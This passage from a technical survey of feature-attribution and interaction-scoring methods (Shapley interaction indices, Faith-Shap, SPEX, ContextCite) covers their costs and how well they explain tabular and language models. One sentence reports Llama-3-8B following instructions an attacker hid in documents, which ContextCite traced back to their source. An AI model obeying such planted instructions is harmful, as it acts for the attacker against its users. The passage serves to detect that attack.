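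All the sampling schemes in the table fix their rule for drawing subsets before the model produces any output. *ShaplEIG* (2026) identifies this as a limitation and applies Bayesian experimental design, which uses the outputs so far to choose the next subset.

### Long documents

A contract can have thousands of words, so ten evaluations per word would require running a large language model tens of thousands of times to explain one answer. According to *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), using far fewer evaluations causes "attribution dilution", in which there are so few samples per feature that the scores are indistinguishable from noise.

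They ran LIME with 1,000 masked inputs on legal contracts and scientific papers, then deleted the words with the highest scores. If the scores were right, the probability of the model's original answer should have dropped. They report no drop for either GPT-4o or DeepSeek V3, even after deleting 100 words. One of their example contracts has 6,000 words, and so 6,000 unknown scores. Even if the model were perfectly additive, 1,000 outputs would not be enough to determine most of those scores unless nearly all of them were zero.

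Focus-LIME uses a cheaper model to narrow the search by scoring paragraphs, keeping the best ones, splitting them into sentences and repeating the process. It then uses the expensive model to score words, masking only those in the selected region and leaving the rest of the document in place. With this narrowing, deleting the 100 highest-scoring words lowered the probability of GPT-4o's answer by 0.75 on contracts and 0.41 on papers. Narrowing helped much less on film reviews averaging 228 words, where it improved the deletion measure by 11 percent. This is consistent with long inputs causing the problem, although the film-review test also used a different model.

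Too few samples may not be the whole explanation, however. Liu and colleagues also ran LIME on the cheap model alone with 10,000 masked inputs, and those scores also produced a drop of zero. Suppose an answer depends on all ten words of a clause being present. If each word is kept with probability 1/2, only about one mask in 1,024 preserves the clause, so nearly every output in the sample is the same. The problem in this case is an interaction between words combined with a poor choice of masks, and taking more samples is an inefficient way to fix it. Focus-LIME changes the masks as well as the number of unknowns, because it leaves everything outside the selected region intact. Its scores therefore measure something different from those of ordinary LIME, and the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from lower estimation error.

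### Leave-one-out scores without one run per token

Leave-one-out avoids heavily masked inputs, but computing the scores directly takes a separate model call for every token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose number of calls does not grow with the length of the prompt. Under an assumption about the model, it estimates all leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls.

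The algorithm fades tokens out gradually instead of deleting them. Each token gets a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted), which controls how much the model's attention layers can draw on it. The output is then a smooth function of these weights, with a Taylor expansion around the full prompt. One backward pass gives the slope for every token at once. Slopes alone can be misleading, as gradient times input shows, so the algorithm also estimates the curvature and higher-order terms by differentiating the gradient again along random directions. Each direction gives an estimate for every token, and the algorithm discards extreme values and averages the rest. Finally, it deletes the few tokens with the least certain estimates and measures their effects exactly.

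The assumption is called stability. Let $\|T^{(r)}\|$ be the square root of the sum of all squared Taylor coefficients of order $r$. Stability requires that, for every $B > 0$,

$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every order $r \ge 1$, with a bound $\alpha(B)$ that does not grow with the length of the prompt. The error guarantee is then $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$. The assumption is strong. It implies that the squared effects of all single deletions add up to at most $\alpha(4)^2/9$, so no more than $1/(9\varepsilon^2)$ tokens can have an effect larger than the permitted error. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 1,111 tokens, whether the prompt has 2,000 tokens or a million. The result thus covers prompts in which a limited number of tokens matter, and not those in which influence keeps accumulating as the text gets longer.

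Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor if it learns about the model only from the model's outputs, gradients and higher derivatives along chosen directions. Their proof uses quadratic functions, where finding the leave-one-out scores amounts to estimating a matrix's diagonal from its products with vectors. An algorithm that uses the internal structure of a particular network could need fewer calls.

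The constants are large, and with the settings in the proof, the algorithm needs about 74,000 calls for an $\varepsilon$ of 1/64 and a 1 percent chance of failure. For shorter prompts, it deletes every token in turn instead. Smaller settings may work in practice. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it computes several orders of derivatives with complex numbers. The method needs access to gradients and attention layers, so it does not work on a model available only through an interface that returns text.

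The only experiment is small. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, a prompt of 12 short passages and a question that only the seventh could answer. They measured the effect of the seventh passage exactly, then kept it in the prompt while estimating the effects of the other 11. Over 128 trials, each using eight random directions, the new estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method. The Taylor coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires. But they acknowledge that deleting each passage in turn would have given all the scores exactly in 12 runs. The coefficients also describe only the passages that had little to do with the answer, at one prompt length, so the experiment does not test whether $\alpha(B)$ stays bounded as prompts grow.

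## What do scores for pairs and larger sets of features add, and what do they cost?

More model evaluations make single-feature scores more precise, but two separate scores still can't express the interaction of 3 between "never" and "fails". The obvious remedy is to give the pair its own score. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) argues for this with a similar example. If a sentiment model handles negation, "not" and "good" should show an interaction, and if they don't, the model needs fixing.

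Scoring every set of features reproduces every output exactly, but it requires $2^d$ scores for $d$ features. A usable explanation has to stop at sets of some size $k$, often 2, and needs a rule for handling interactions among more than $k$ features.

### Four rules for stopping early

All four common rules start from the joint effect of a pair when the features in a set $R$ are already present:

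$$\Delta_{ij} f(R) = f(R \cup \{i,j\}) - f(R \cup \{i\}) - f(R \cup \{j\}) + f(R)$$

For "never fails", $R$ can only be empty, and the joint effect is 3. With more features, the joint effect can depend on $R$.

**The Shapley interaction index** averages the joint effect over all sets $R$, giving each size of $R$ the same total weight. For a single feature, the same procedure gives the Shapley value. Shapley values already add up to the full change in output, so adding pair scores usually makes the total wrong. In "never fails", each word scores 0.5 and the pair scores 3, which add up to 4, while the output changes by 1.

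**n-Shapley values**, which Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, introduced, correct the total. Here $n$ is the highest order in the explanation. With $I$ for the Shapley interaction index, the score of a set $S$ is

$$\Phi^n(S) = \sum_{j=0}^{n-|S|} B_j \sum_{\substack{K \subseteq D \setminus S \\ |K| = j}} I(S \cup K)$$

where the $B_j$ are the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on. For $n = 2$, the pair scores stay as they are, and each feature's score is its Shapley value minus half of every pair score that involves it. "Never" then gets $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$.

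**The Shapley–Taylor index** scores sets of up to $k$ features. A set with fewer than $k$ features gets its AND coefficient as its score. For a set of exactly $k$ features, the method puts all features in a random order, measures the set's joint effect given the features that come before all of its members, and averages that effect over orders.

**Faith-Shap**, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. It gives every set of up to $k$ features a score $\mathcal{E}(T)$ and minimises

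$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|) \Big( f(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le k} \mathcal{E}(T) \Big)^2$$

with the usual Shapley weights $w$, subject to an exact match on the empty and full inputs. A variant called Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally and gives up the exact match.

| Rule | Scores sum to the change in output | Best fit under the Shapley weights | Recovers a model with no interactions above order $k$ |
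| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index | no | no | highest order only |
| n-Shapley values | yes | not in general | yes |
| Shapley–Taylor | yes | not in general | yes |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | yes |

Bordt and von Luxburg proved the three "yes" entries in the last column. If the model is a GAM whose terms each involve at most $k$ features, all three rules return exactly the AND coefficients of those terms. This holds under marginal removal even when features are correlated, but conditional removal requires independent features because correlation alone can then create interactions.

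### One model, different pair scores

The rules give different scores when a model has an interaction among more than $k$ features. Take $f = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros and $k = 2$. The sets $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ each have an AND coefficient of 1, and the output is 3. All the rules are linear, so it is enough to work out how each one handles the triple.

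Under Shapley–Taylor, a pair's joint effect includes the triple's effect only if the third feature was added before both, so only the last two features added get credit. Each pair comes last in a third of all orders, so it receives 1/3, and single features receive nothing.

Faith-Shap requires solving a regression. By symmetry, each single feature gets the same score $s$ and each pair the same score $p$. The explanation must match the model exactly on the full input, so $3s + 3p = 1$. The triple contributes nothing when only one or two features are present, but the explanation predicts $s$ for one feature and $2s + p = s + 1/3$ for two. With three features in total, subsets of one and two features have the same weight, so the regression minimises $s^2 + (s + 1/3)^2$, which gives $s = -1/6$ and $p = 1/2$.

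| Set | AND coefficient | Shapley interaction index | n-Shapley and Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 11/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 5/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 4/3 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sum of listed scores | 2 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |

The n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap agree here, but they differ once four or more features interact. All the rules give $x_2$ and $x_3$ a positive pair score, although those two features do nothing together unless $x_1$ is present. Faith-Shap also gives $x_3$ a negative score of its own, even though adding $x_3$ never lowers the output. Its scores are the coefficients of a fitted curve, so reading them one at a time can be misleading.

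Adding pair scores makes the predictions much more accurate, and the choice between Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor matters much less. With Shapley values alone, the total squared error is 4.67. Faith-Shap misses each of the six partly masked inputs by 1/6, for a total of 0.17. Shapley–Taylor is exact on the single-feature inputs and misses each of the three two-feature inputs by 1/3, for a total of 0.33.

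If each pair's score is split equally between its members, all the rules whose scores sum to the output give the ordinary Shapley values. For $x_1$, Shapley–Taylor gives $1 + \frac{1}{2}(4/3 + 1/3) = 11/6$ and Faith-Shap gives $5/6 + \frac{1}{2}(3/2 + 1/2) = 11/6$. The results must match because the split scores satisfy the conditions that only Shapley values satisfy.

Shapley–Taylor can fail badly in larger examples. Tsai and colleagues describe a team of 11 people in which each person contributes 1, friction subtracts 0.2 for every pair, and a person working alone produces nothing. The full team's output is $11 - 55 \times 0.2 = 0$. Shapley–Taylor scores each person by what they produce alone, so every individual score is 0. The 55 pair scores are identical and must then add up to 0, so they are all 0 too. Faith-Shap assigns about 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair, close to the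 1 and −0.2 used to build the example. If friction falls to 0.1 per pair, Shapley–Taylor gives every pair a score of +0.1, which suggests that people help each other.

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed Shapley–Taylor to keep larger interactions out of the lower-order scores, and they acknowledge that the top-order scores then have to absorb them. This design makes a single-feature score easy to interpret as the effect of adding that feature to an empty input.

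### Interactions above the cut-off

A cut-off at order $k$ recreates the additive problem one level up. Single-feature scores have to absorb every interaction, and pair scores have to absorb every interaction among three or more features. The rules differ only in how they distribute it. For an AND term of size 1 with $t \ge 3$ features, stopping at pairs gives these scores:

| Rule | Each pair | Each single feature | Sum |
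| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index | $\frac{1}{t-1}$ | $\frac{1}{t}$ | $1 + \frac{t}{2}$ |
| n-Shapley values | $\frac{1}{t-1}$ | $\frac{1}{t} - \frac{1}{2}$ | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | $\frac{2}{t(t-1)}$ | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | $\frac{6}{t(t+1)}$ | $-\frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}$ | 1 |

For the AND of ten features, removing any one feature changes the output from 1 to 0. After that removal, Shapley values predict an output of 0.9, Shapley–Taylor predicts 0.8, Faith-Shap predicts 0.65 and n-Shapley values predict 0.4. When half of the features are present, the true output is also 0, but n-Shapley values predict −0.89.

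A reader can't tell from the scores that anything is missing. The function $x_1x_2x_3$ has the same Faith-Shap scores of order 2 as a model that consists of three pair terms with coefficient 1/2 and three single-feature terms with coefficient −1/6. Enouen and Liu proved the general version of this limit, which is similar to their result for SHAP.

How much it helps to score larger sets of features depends on the model. In the earlier example of many weak parity interactions between pairs, single-feature scores explained 9 percent of the variation at 1,001 features, and adding pair terms would raise that to 100 percent. For the AND of ten features, the best possible $R^2$ over equally weighted masks rises from 1 percent with single features to 5 percent with pairs, 17 percent with triples and 62 percent with sets of up to five. For a majority vote among 101 features, adding the 5,050 pairs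 doesn't improve $R^2$, because the vote's parity terms all have odd order, but adding the 166,650 triples raises it from 64 to 75 percent.

### How much interaction trained classifiers contain

Bordt and von Luxburg measured the order of the interactions in real classifiers. They computed all the AND coefficients with marginal removal and took the average order, weighted by the coefficients' absolute size:

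$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_S |S| \cdot |a(S)|\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_S |a(S)|\right]}$$

The expectation is an average over the inputs in a dataset. The experiments compared a GAM without interactions, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples. Two of the four datasets came from the 2016 census in California, with ten features each. In one, with 152,149 people, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. In the other, with 133,549 people, it is to predict whether the commute takes more than 20 minutes. The remaining two were a credit dataset with 1,000 records, reduced from 20 features to 10, and the Iris dataset of 150 flowers with four features.

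The published plot of the averages mainly shows how widely the classifiers differ. On the larger datasets, some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the GAM, but more interaction did not reliably mean more accuracy. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, had a very high average order and tended to be less accurate than the GAM. Its predictions are still easy to explain in another way, by showing the neighbours that decided them, so a high average order does not make a model incomprehensible.

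The measure depends on the AND form, in which a pure three-way parity term has an average order of only 2. Noise also inflates it, because an AND coefficient of order $j$ combines $2^j$ outputs and accumulates their errors. If the outputs for ten features were only independent noise, the average order would be about 5.9.

Bordt and von Luxburg found that, for the nearest-neighbour model of commuting times, averaging each masked output over 500 records produced false interactions of orders four and five. With 5,000 records, many of these disappeared, although many small individual coefficients were still imprecise. Using all 133,549 records changed the overall picture very little. In a separate test on artificial functions with a single known interaction, they estimated a three-way interaction precisely. They also detected a seven-way interaction reliably, but measuring it precisely would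 have taken too many samples to be practical.

### The cost of listing every set

The number of sets of $k$ features out of $d$ grows roughly as $d^k/k!$. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four. Fitting a score for every pair takes at least as many model evaluations as scores, about half a million, unless we assume most scores are zero.

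Existing software reaches its limit much earlier. According to PyPI's *Welcome to the nshap Package!*, Bordt and von Luxburg's implementation works in practice for up to about ten features. It evaluates all $2^d$ masks whatever order is requested, so requesting only pairs doesn't reduce the number of evaluations. By default it averages each masked output over 1,000 records, so one ten-feature explanation takes about a million predictions. Kang and colleagues put the limit for earlier interaction methods at about 20 features. Their own method, SPEX, avoids listing every interaction by searching for the few large ones.

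Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest computing single-feature scores first and then looking for interactions only among the features that score highly. This takes little compute, but it can discard features that matter. When the output is the parity of two features, both Shapley values are zero, so the shortlist would leave out both, even though together they determine the output.

Long lists of scores are also hard to read. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) computed n-Shapley values of every order for one prediction of bicycle rentals. Of the 1,024 subsets of ten features, 751 had a non-zero score. Temperature had positive and negative interactions of similar strength, and it was hard to tell which mattered. The plain SHAP explanation was short but odd, since it listed winter as a reason for high demand and a medium temperature as a reason for low demand.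 The prediction actually depended on the day being dry and warm for winter.

### Models built from interaction terms

Another option is to limit the interactions when building the model, so that the explanation has nothing to leave out. Enouen and Liu note that GAMs with single-feature and pair terms are often enough for state-of-the-art accuracy on tabular data. A *neural additive model* is a GAM in which each term is a small neural network. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study versions with terms for larger sets:

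$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{H}} f_T(x_T)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\mathcal{H}$ lists the sets that have a term. They ask for a guarantee instead of scores. Given a prediction, what is the smallest set of features that fixes it, however the other features vary within an allowed range?

Without interactions, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a model's prediction is mostly a matter of sorting. Letting a feature vary can lower the model's confidence by some maximum amount, and these losses add up. One can let the features with the smallest losses vary first, stop before the total is large enough to overturn the prediction, and keep the rest fixed. Finding each maximum loss can be hard. Bassan and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-hard for neural additive models with continuous features, even without interactions. But the number of maximum losses to calculate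 grows only linearly with the number of features.

The sorting argument fails when features interact, because the loss from releasing one feature depends on which others are free. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem is then as hard as it is for unrestricted neural networks, even if each term involves at most a fixed number of features. Under standard assumptions, the worst case requires exponentially many checks, each itself a hard problem.

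They offer two ways around this result. One is to require a stronger guarantee that is easier to verify. The prediction must stay the same even if the free features take different values in different terms. Suppose a model has the terms $f_{12}$ and $f_{23}$, and only $x_2$ is free. If $x_2 = 0$, the terms are −2 and 3, and if $x_2 = 1$, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so fixing $x_1$ and $x_3$ guarantees a positive prediction. The stronger test evaluates $f_{12}$ at $x_2 = 0$ and $f_{23}$ at $x_2 = 1$, gets −4, and rejects the set. It never accepts a wrong set, but it may require fixing more features than necessary.

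The other way is to keep the interactions sparse. The method groups features that share a term, merges overlapping groups, and treats each merged group as a unit. It then finds the smallest set under the ordinary guarantee, with computation that grows exponentially only in the size of the largest group. How the terms connect matters more than how many there are. A chain of pairs, $\{1,2\}, \{2,3\}, \{3,4\}, \ldots$, has fewer than $d$ interactions but merges all $d$ features into one group.

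Refaeli and colleagues compared both approaches with two versions of a greedy search that releases one feature at a time, using nine tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. In sparse models with pair terms, their explanations were smaller on average than those from both greedy versions on all nine datasets, though sometimes only slightly (15.7 against 15.8 percent of the features on California house prices). On a dataset of credit applications, their explanations included 21 percent of the features, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the greedy searches. In dense models with a term for every pair, the method with the stronger guarantee gave the smallest explanations on only four datasets, although it was usually much faster. On the two datasets where an exhaustive search could find the true minimum for every case or nearly every case, both with eight features, this method used about 25 to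 30 percent more features than necessary.

Raising the order soon became expensive, even in sparse models. These are the results for bicycle rentals:

| Highest order of a term | Limit on merged group size | Accuracy | Mean time per explanation | Solved within an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 91.6% | 243 s | nearly all |
| 3 | 5 | 91.8% | 914 s | nearly all |
| 4 | 6 | 93.0% | 3,501 s | 31.8% |

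The time for order four covers only the cases the method solved, which were probably the easier ones. This dataset has 12 features, so the difficulty came from the interactions, not from a long input.

The guarantees in these tests were also local, since continuous features could move by only 0.1 on a standardised scale. When Refaeli and colleagues let these features take any value in the training data's range on a heart-disease dataset, the average explanation in the dense model grew from 29 to 61 percent of all features.

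To see whether sparse structure occurs in practice, the researchers trained ordinary networks on two medical datasets, detected the main interactions and built additive models from those alone. The largest merged groups had three or four features, and the method solved every case. Accuracy fell from 75.3 to 72.7 percent on diabetes and from 86.9 to 83.6 percent on heart disease. That is a moderate loss of accuracy in exchange for an exact explanation, but these datasets have only 8 and 13 features, so the result is weak evidence about inputs with hundreds.

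### Can people use interaction scores?

There is little evidence, and most of it is discouraging. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool that displays interactions by adding one feature at a time to a subset of similar cases. All the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning and knew SHAP. They quickly understood the display for one feature, and with some help they could follow it as more features were added. The hardest part was the picture of the interaction effect itself, which every participant struggled with and three eventually felt they understood.

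People without that background had trouble even with pairs. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of two interacting features. Some still saw why it could be useful. One participant considered age and body weight together when reasoning about diabetes risk, and suggested that the system pick out the combinations worth looking at.

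Both studies tested pictures, so they do not show whether a list of Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap scores would be easier or harder to use. A negative Faith-Shap score for a feature that never lowers the output would confuse most readers of such a list. Bordt and von Luxburg draw each feature's Shapley value as a stack of coloured bars, one colour for each order of interaction. The chart is as short as a SHAP chart and shows how much of each score comes from interactions, but in general it does not show which features interact with which. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a survey of the field, called for better ways of displaying interactions among several features and for more advanced user studies.

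## How well do separate scores predict language models with hundreds of inputs?

A prompt can contain hundreds of words or sentences, too many to give every pair and triple its own score. An analyst can keep one score per input and accept the additive error, or search for the few interactions that matter most. In tests of small language models on texts of more than 128 words, the best single-feature scores explained between 43 and 63 percent of the variation in output across random masks. Adding interactions raised this by 4 to 24 percentage points.

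### The case for one score per sentence

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) makes a good case for additive scores. It estimates which sentences of a supplied document led a language model to write a particular statement. The method deletes each sentence with probability 1/2 and measures the probability that the model would still write the statement. It repeats this with new random deletions, often only 32 times, then fits a sum of sentence scores to the logit of that probability, using the lasso to set most scores to zero.

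In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, two of which mattered. The outputs formed four clusters, one for each combination of the two being present or absent. The effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

Ordinary regression can't determine 98 scores from 32 outputs, but the lasso can if most of the true scores are zero. If only $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of masks it needs grows in proportion to $k \log d$, so longer documents need few extra masks as long as $k$ stays small. To check whether $k$ is small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted those that changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. There were usually few, even in long documents. However, this count misses sentences whose content appears elsewhere in the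 document.

The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks:

- answering questions from a Wikipedia article (TyDi QA, 166 sentences on average and up to 872)
- answering questions that combine facts from several documents (HotpotQA, 42 sentences on average)
- summarising news articles (CNN DailyMail, 32 sentences on average)

One test deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. The other checked how well the summed scores ranked random deletions by their effect. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both tests, and it improved with more masks. It also beat the alternatives in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. When KernelSHAP's weighting of masks replaced ContextCite's equal weighting, the sentences it picked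 were less influential, especially with few masks.

The ranking test is less strict than $R^2$ because it measures only whether the scores put masked prompts in the right order, not how far off the predictions are. If the output always rises with the sum of the scores, the rank correlation is 1, even if nearly all of the rise happens in a narrow range. So ContextCite's $R^2$ could be much lower even though its rankings are good.

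On DROP, a reading task, the scores ranked deletions less well when the researchers scored single words instead of sentences. The researchers suggest this may be because a statement depends on many words, which makes the lasso's assumption less accurate, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. More masks would help with the first problem but not the second.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect additive scores to fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the information is lost only when all of them are removed. Suppose the output has one value when at least one of $r$ copies is present and another when none is. This is the OR function, so the best additive $R^2$ is $r/(2^r - 1)$, which is 67 percent for two copies and 16 percent for five. They recommend setting aside a few masked prompts to check each explanation, which would expose such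 failures if the sample included masks that remove every copy.

Additive scores work best when one sentence has a dominant effect. One experiment covered 91 cases in which Llama-3-8B followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90 of them.

### Sums of small deletions

Random masks delete about half the document. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) tested additivity while deleting much less of the prompt, and on a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They computed leave-one-out scores for every sentence in a set of HotpotQA prompts and added up the scores within each paragraph. These sums had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of deleting the whole paragraph.

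The aim was to find a shortcut for computing leave-one-out scores. If the sums are accurate, one can score whole paragraphs first and then score single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. The high correlation supports that use, but it is weaker evidence that the sums are accurate predictions, since it would be just as high if every sum were twice the true effect. Most paragraphs in these prompts are also irrelevant, so a few with large effects can largely determine the correlation. The test covers only sentences in the same paragraph, so it would not detect an interaction between two paragraphs, even though HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from different ones.

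### How SPEX searches for interactions

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, approximates the output by a sum of parity terms, each defined on a set of features, and assumes that only a few terms have large coefficients. Regression could estimate those coefficients if the right sets were known, but a long prompt has too many sets to try. SPEX avoids listing every set by choosing masks that make the coefficients add up in known groups.

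The masks can be generated with eight switches, each wired to a random half of the features. Flipping a switch changes each feature wired to it from kept to masked or back. The switches have $2^8 = 256$ settings, each of which produces one mask. A parity term changes sign when a switch flips an odd number of the term's features. If two terms change sign for the same switches, they change sign together across all the masks, so the outputs determine only the sum of their coefficients. The 256 outputs therefore give 256 such sums, or bins, and each coefficient falls into exactly one. If only a few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.

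SPEX then finds which set of features each large coefficient belongs to. It runs the 256 masks again with a fixed selection of features flipped in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if the selection includes an odd number of its features. Suppose a bin has the value 0.6, which becomes −0.6 when either feature 3 or feature 8 alone is flipped in every mask, and stays at 0.6 when any other single feature is flipped. The large coefficient then belongs to the pair of features 3 and 8.

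Flipping features one at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 features. SPEX takes 55 because it chooses which features to flip in each repetition using a BCH code, an error-correcting code that can locate a few wrong bits in a long digital message from a short list of checks. SPEX treats the features in the unknown set as the wrong bits and the observed sign changes as the checks. Smaller coefficients in the same bin can corrupt some of the signs. In the basic version, decoding is guaranteed to succeed if the number of features in the set plus the number of corrupted signs is at most five. SPEX also tries both values for the least certain signs, which lets it tolerate more noise, but it still searches only for sets of up to five features.

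The last step, message passing, separates large coefficients that share a bin. SPEX uses three independent sets of switches, so two coefficients that share a bin in one set usually fall into different bins in another. After decoding a coefficient, SPEX estimates its size and subtracts it from its bin in each set. This can leave another bin with a single large coefficient, which SPEX can then decode. SPEX repeats this until it finds no new coefficients.

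The number of evaluations grows slowly with input length, from 16,128 for about ten features to 43,008 for 1,000 to 2,000, but this is still a lot of computation to explain one answer from a large model. For inputs of up to 14 features, running every possible mask would take fewer evaluations.

### Does the additive fit get worse on longer inputs?

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In Sentiment, the small language model DistilBERT rated film reviews, with words as features. In DROP and HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered questions about a text, with words as features in DROP and sentences in HotpotQA. The researchers replaced masked words or sentences with a marker for unknown words and measured $R^2$ on fresh random masks. The single-feature column below gives the results for Banzhaf values, which are the best additive fit when all masks count equally.

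| Task and number of inputs | Single-feature $R^2$ | SPEX $R^2$ | SHAP $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Sentiment, 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 | −3.94 |
| Sentiment, 512–1,013 | 0.61 | 0.73 | −4.78 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
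| DROP, 256–511 | 0.44 | 0.48 | −5.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 | −0.31 |

As inputs got longer, the additive fit worsened on Sentiment and improved on DROP and HotpotQA. Most of the decline on Sentiment happened below about 60 words, and $R^2$ then fell by only 0.09 up to 2,000 words. SPEX's advantage tended to shrink on longer inputs. Kang and colleagues summarise the gain as about 20 percent, but the difference in $R^2$ in the table ranges from 0.04 to 0.49.

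Estimation error explains little of this. With so many masks, it lowers the single-feature $R^2$ by about 0.02 for the longest reviews and much less for shorter ones, according to the usual formula for least squares. The values in the single-feature column are therefore close to the highest that any additive explanation could reach on these masks.

The comparison across lengths also uses different texts in each group, with only 20 reviews per group for Sentiment, so long reviews may differ from short ones in more than length. The standard version of DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so many words in the longest reviews probably had no effect on the output. The last two Sentiment rows may therefore be weak evidence about models that use 1,000 inputs.

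SHAP's negative $R^2$ values come from its requirement to match the model's output exactly on the full and empty inputs, so they don't show that single-feature scores must fail. Banzhaf values also give each word one score but don't have this requirement, and their $R^2$ was 0.59, compared with −17.31 for SHAP.

The HotpotQA results can be consistent with those of ContextCite, whose scores predicted deletions well on the same dataset. For a least-squares fit, an $R^2$ of 0.45 corresponds to a correlation of 0.67 between predictions and outputs, which is enough to rank most deletions in roughly the right order. The two studies also used different models, and ContextCite explained one statement at a time, while Kang and colleagues explained the whole answer.

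All of these $R^2$ values were measured on prompts with about half of their content missing, so they may not show how well the scores predict the effect of deleting a sentence or two. A random mask of a 500-word review nearly always leaves between 215 and 285 words. Ordinary training also does not prepare Llama for text in which markers replace about half the words.

Two linear explanations can predict a model about equally well on held-out masks and still differ on which words matter. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that changing how altered inputs are sampled could change a linear explanation's coefficients and feature rankings without a comparable change in its accuracy.

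### The trolley problem that GPT-4o mini got wrong

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine GPT-4o mini's wrong answer to a modified trolley problem. In the usual problem, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the people, and pulling the lever might strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. The model has to say whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The right answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time.

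According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" did the most to push the model towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Single-word scores could not have shown that these words act as a group. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle, in which these words occur together and pulling the lever is a common answer. This explanation is plausible, but the interaction alone doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to replace "trolley" and "lever" with other words while keeping the situation the same.

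They did directly test a different explanation on Llama-3.2-3B, which answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching, although that sentence is an extra reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent, so it did mislead the model, but the model still answered incorrectly about four times out of five without it.

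### Large interactions and their subsets

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of evaluations about tenfold by using another regularity, which is that when a set of features has a large parity coefficient, its subsets often do too. They took the sets with the $k$ largest coefficients for a model's output, removed one feature at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller set was also among the top $k$. On average, more than 80 percent of the smaller sets were, in both a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

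That figure should be compared with what chance would produce, because single features raise it automatically. A single feature's only smaller subset is the empty set, which counts as present whenever the constant is among the large coefficients. Suppose the list contains the constant, 149 of 298 single features and 50 pairs chosen at random. Half of the pairs' members would be on the list by chance, and the measure would be 87.5 percent. Butler and colleagues report high values for stricter versions of the measure too, including one that requires every subset to be on the list, but single features also raise those. They computed the measure only after SPEX had reached an $R^2$ above 0.9, so it describes outputs that SPEX could already explain well.

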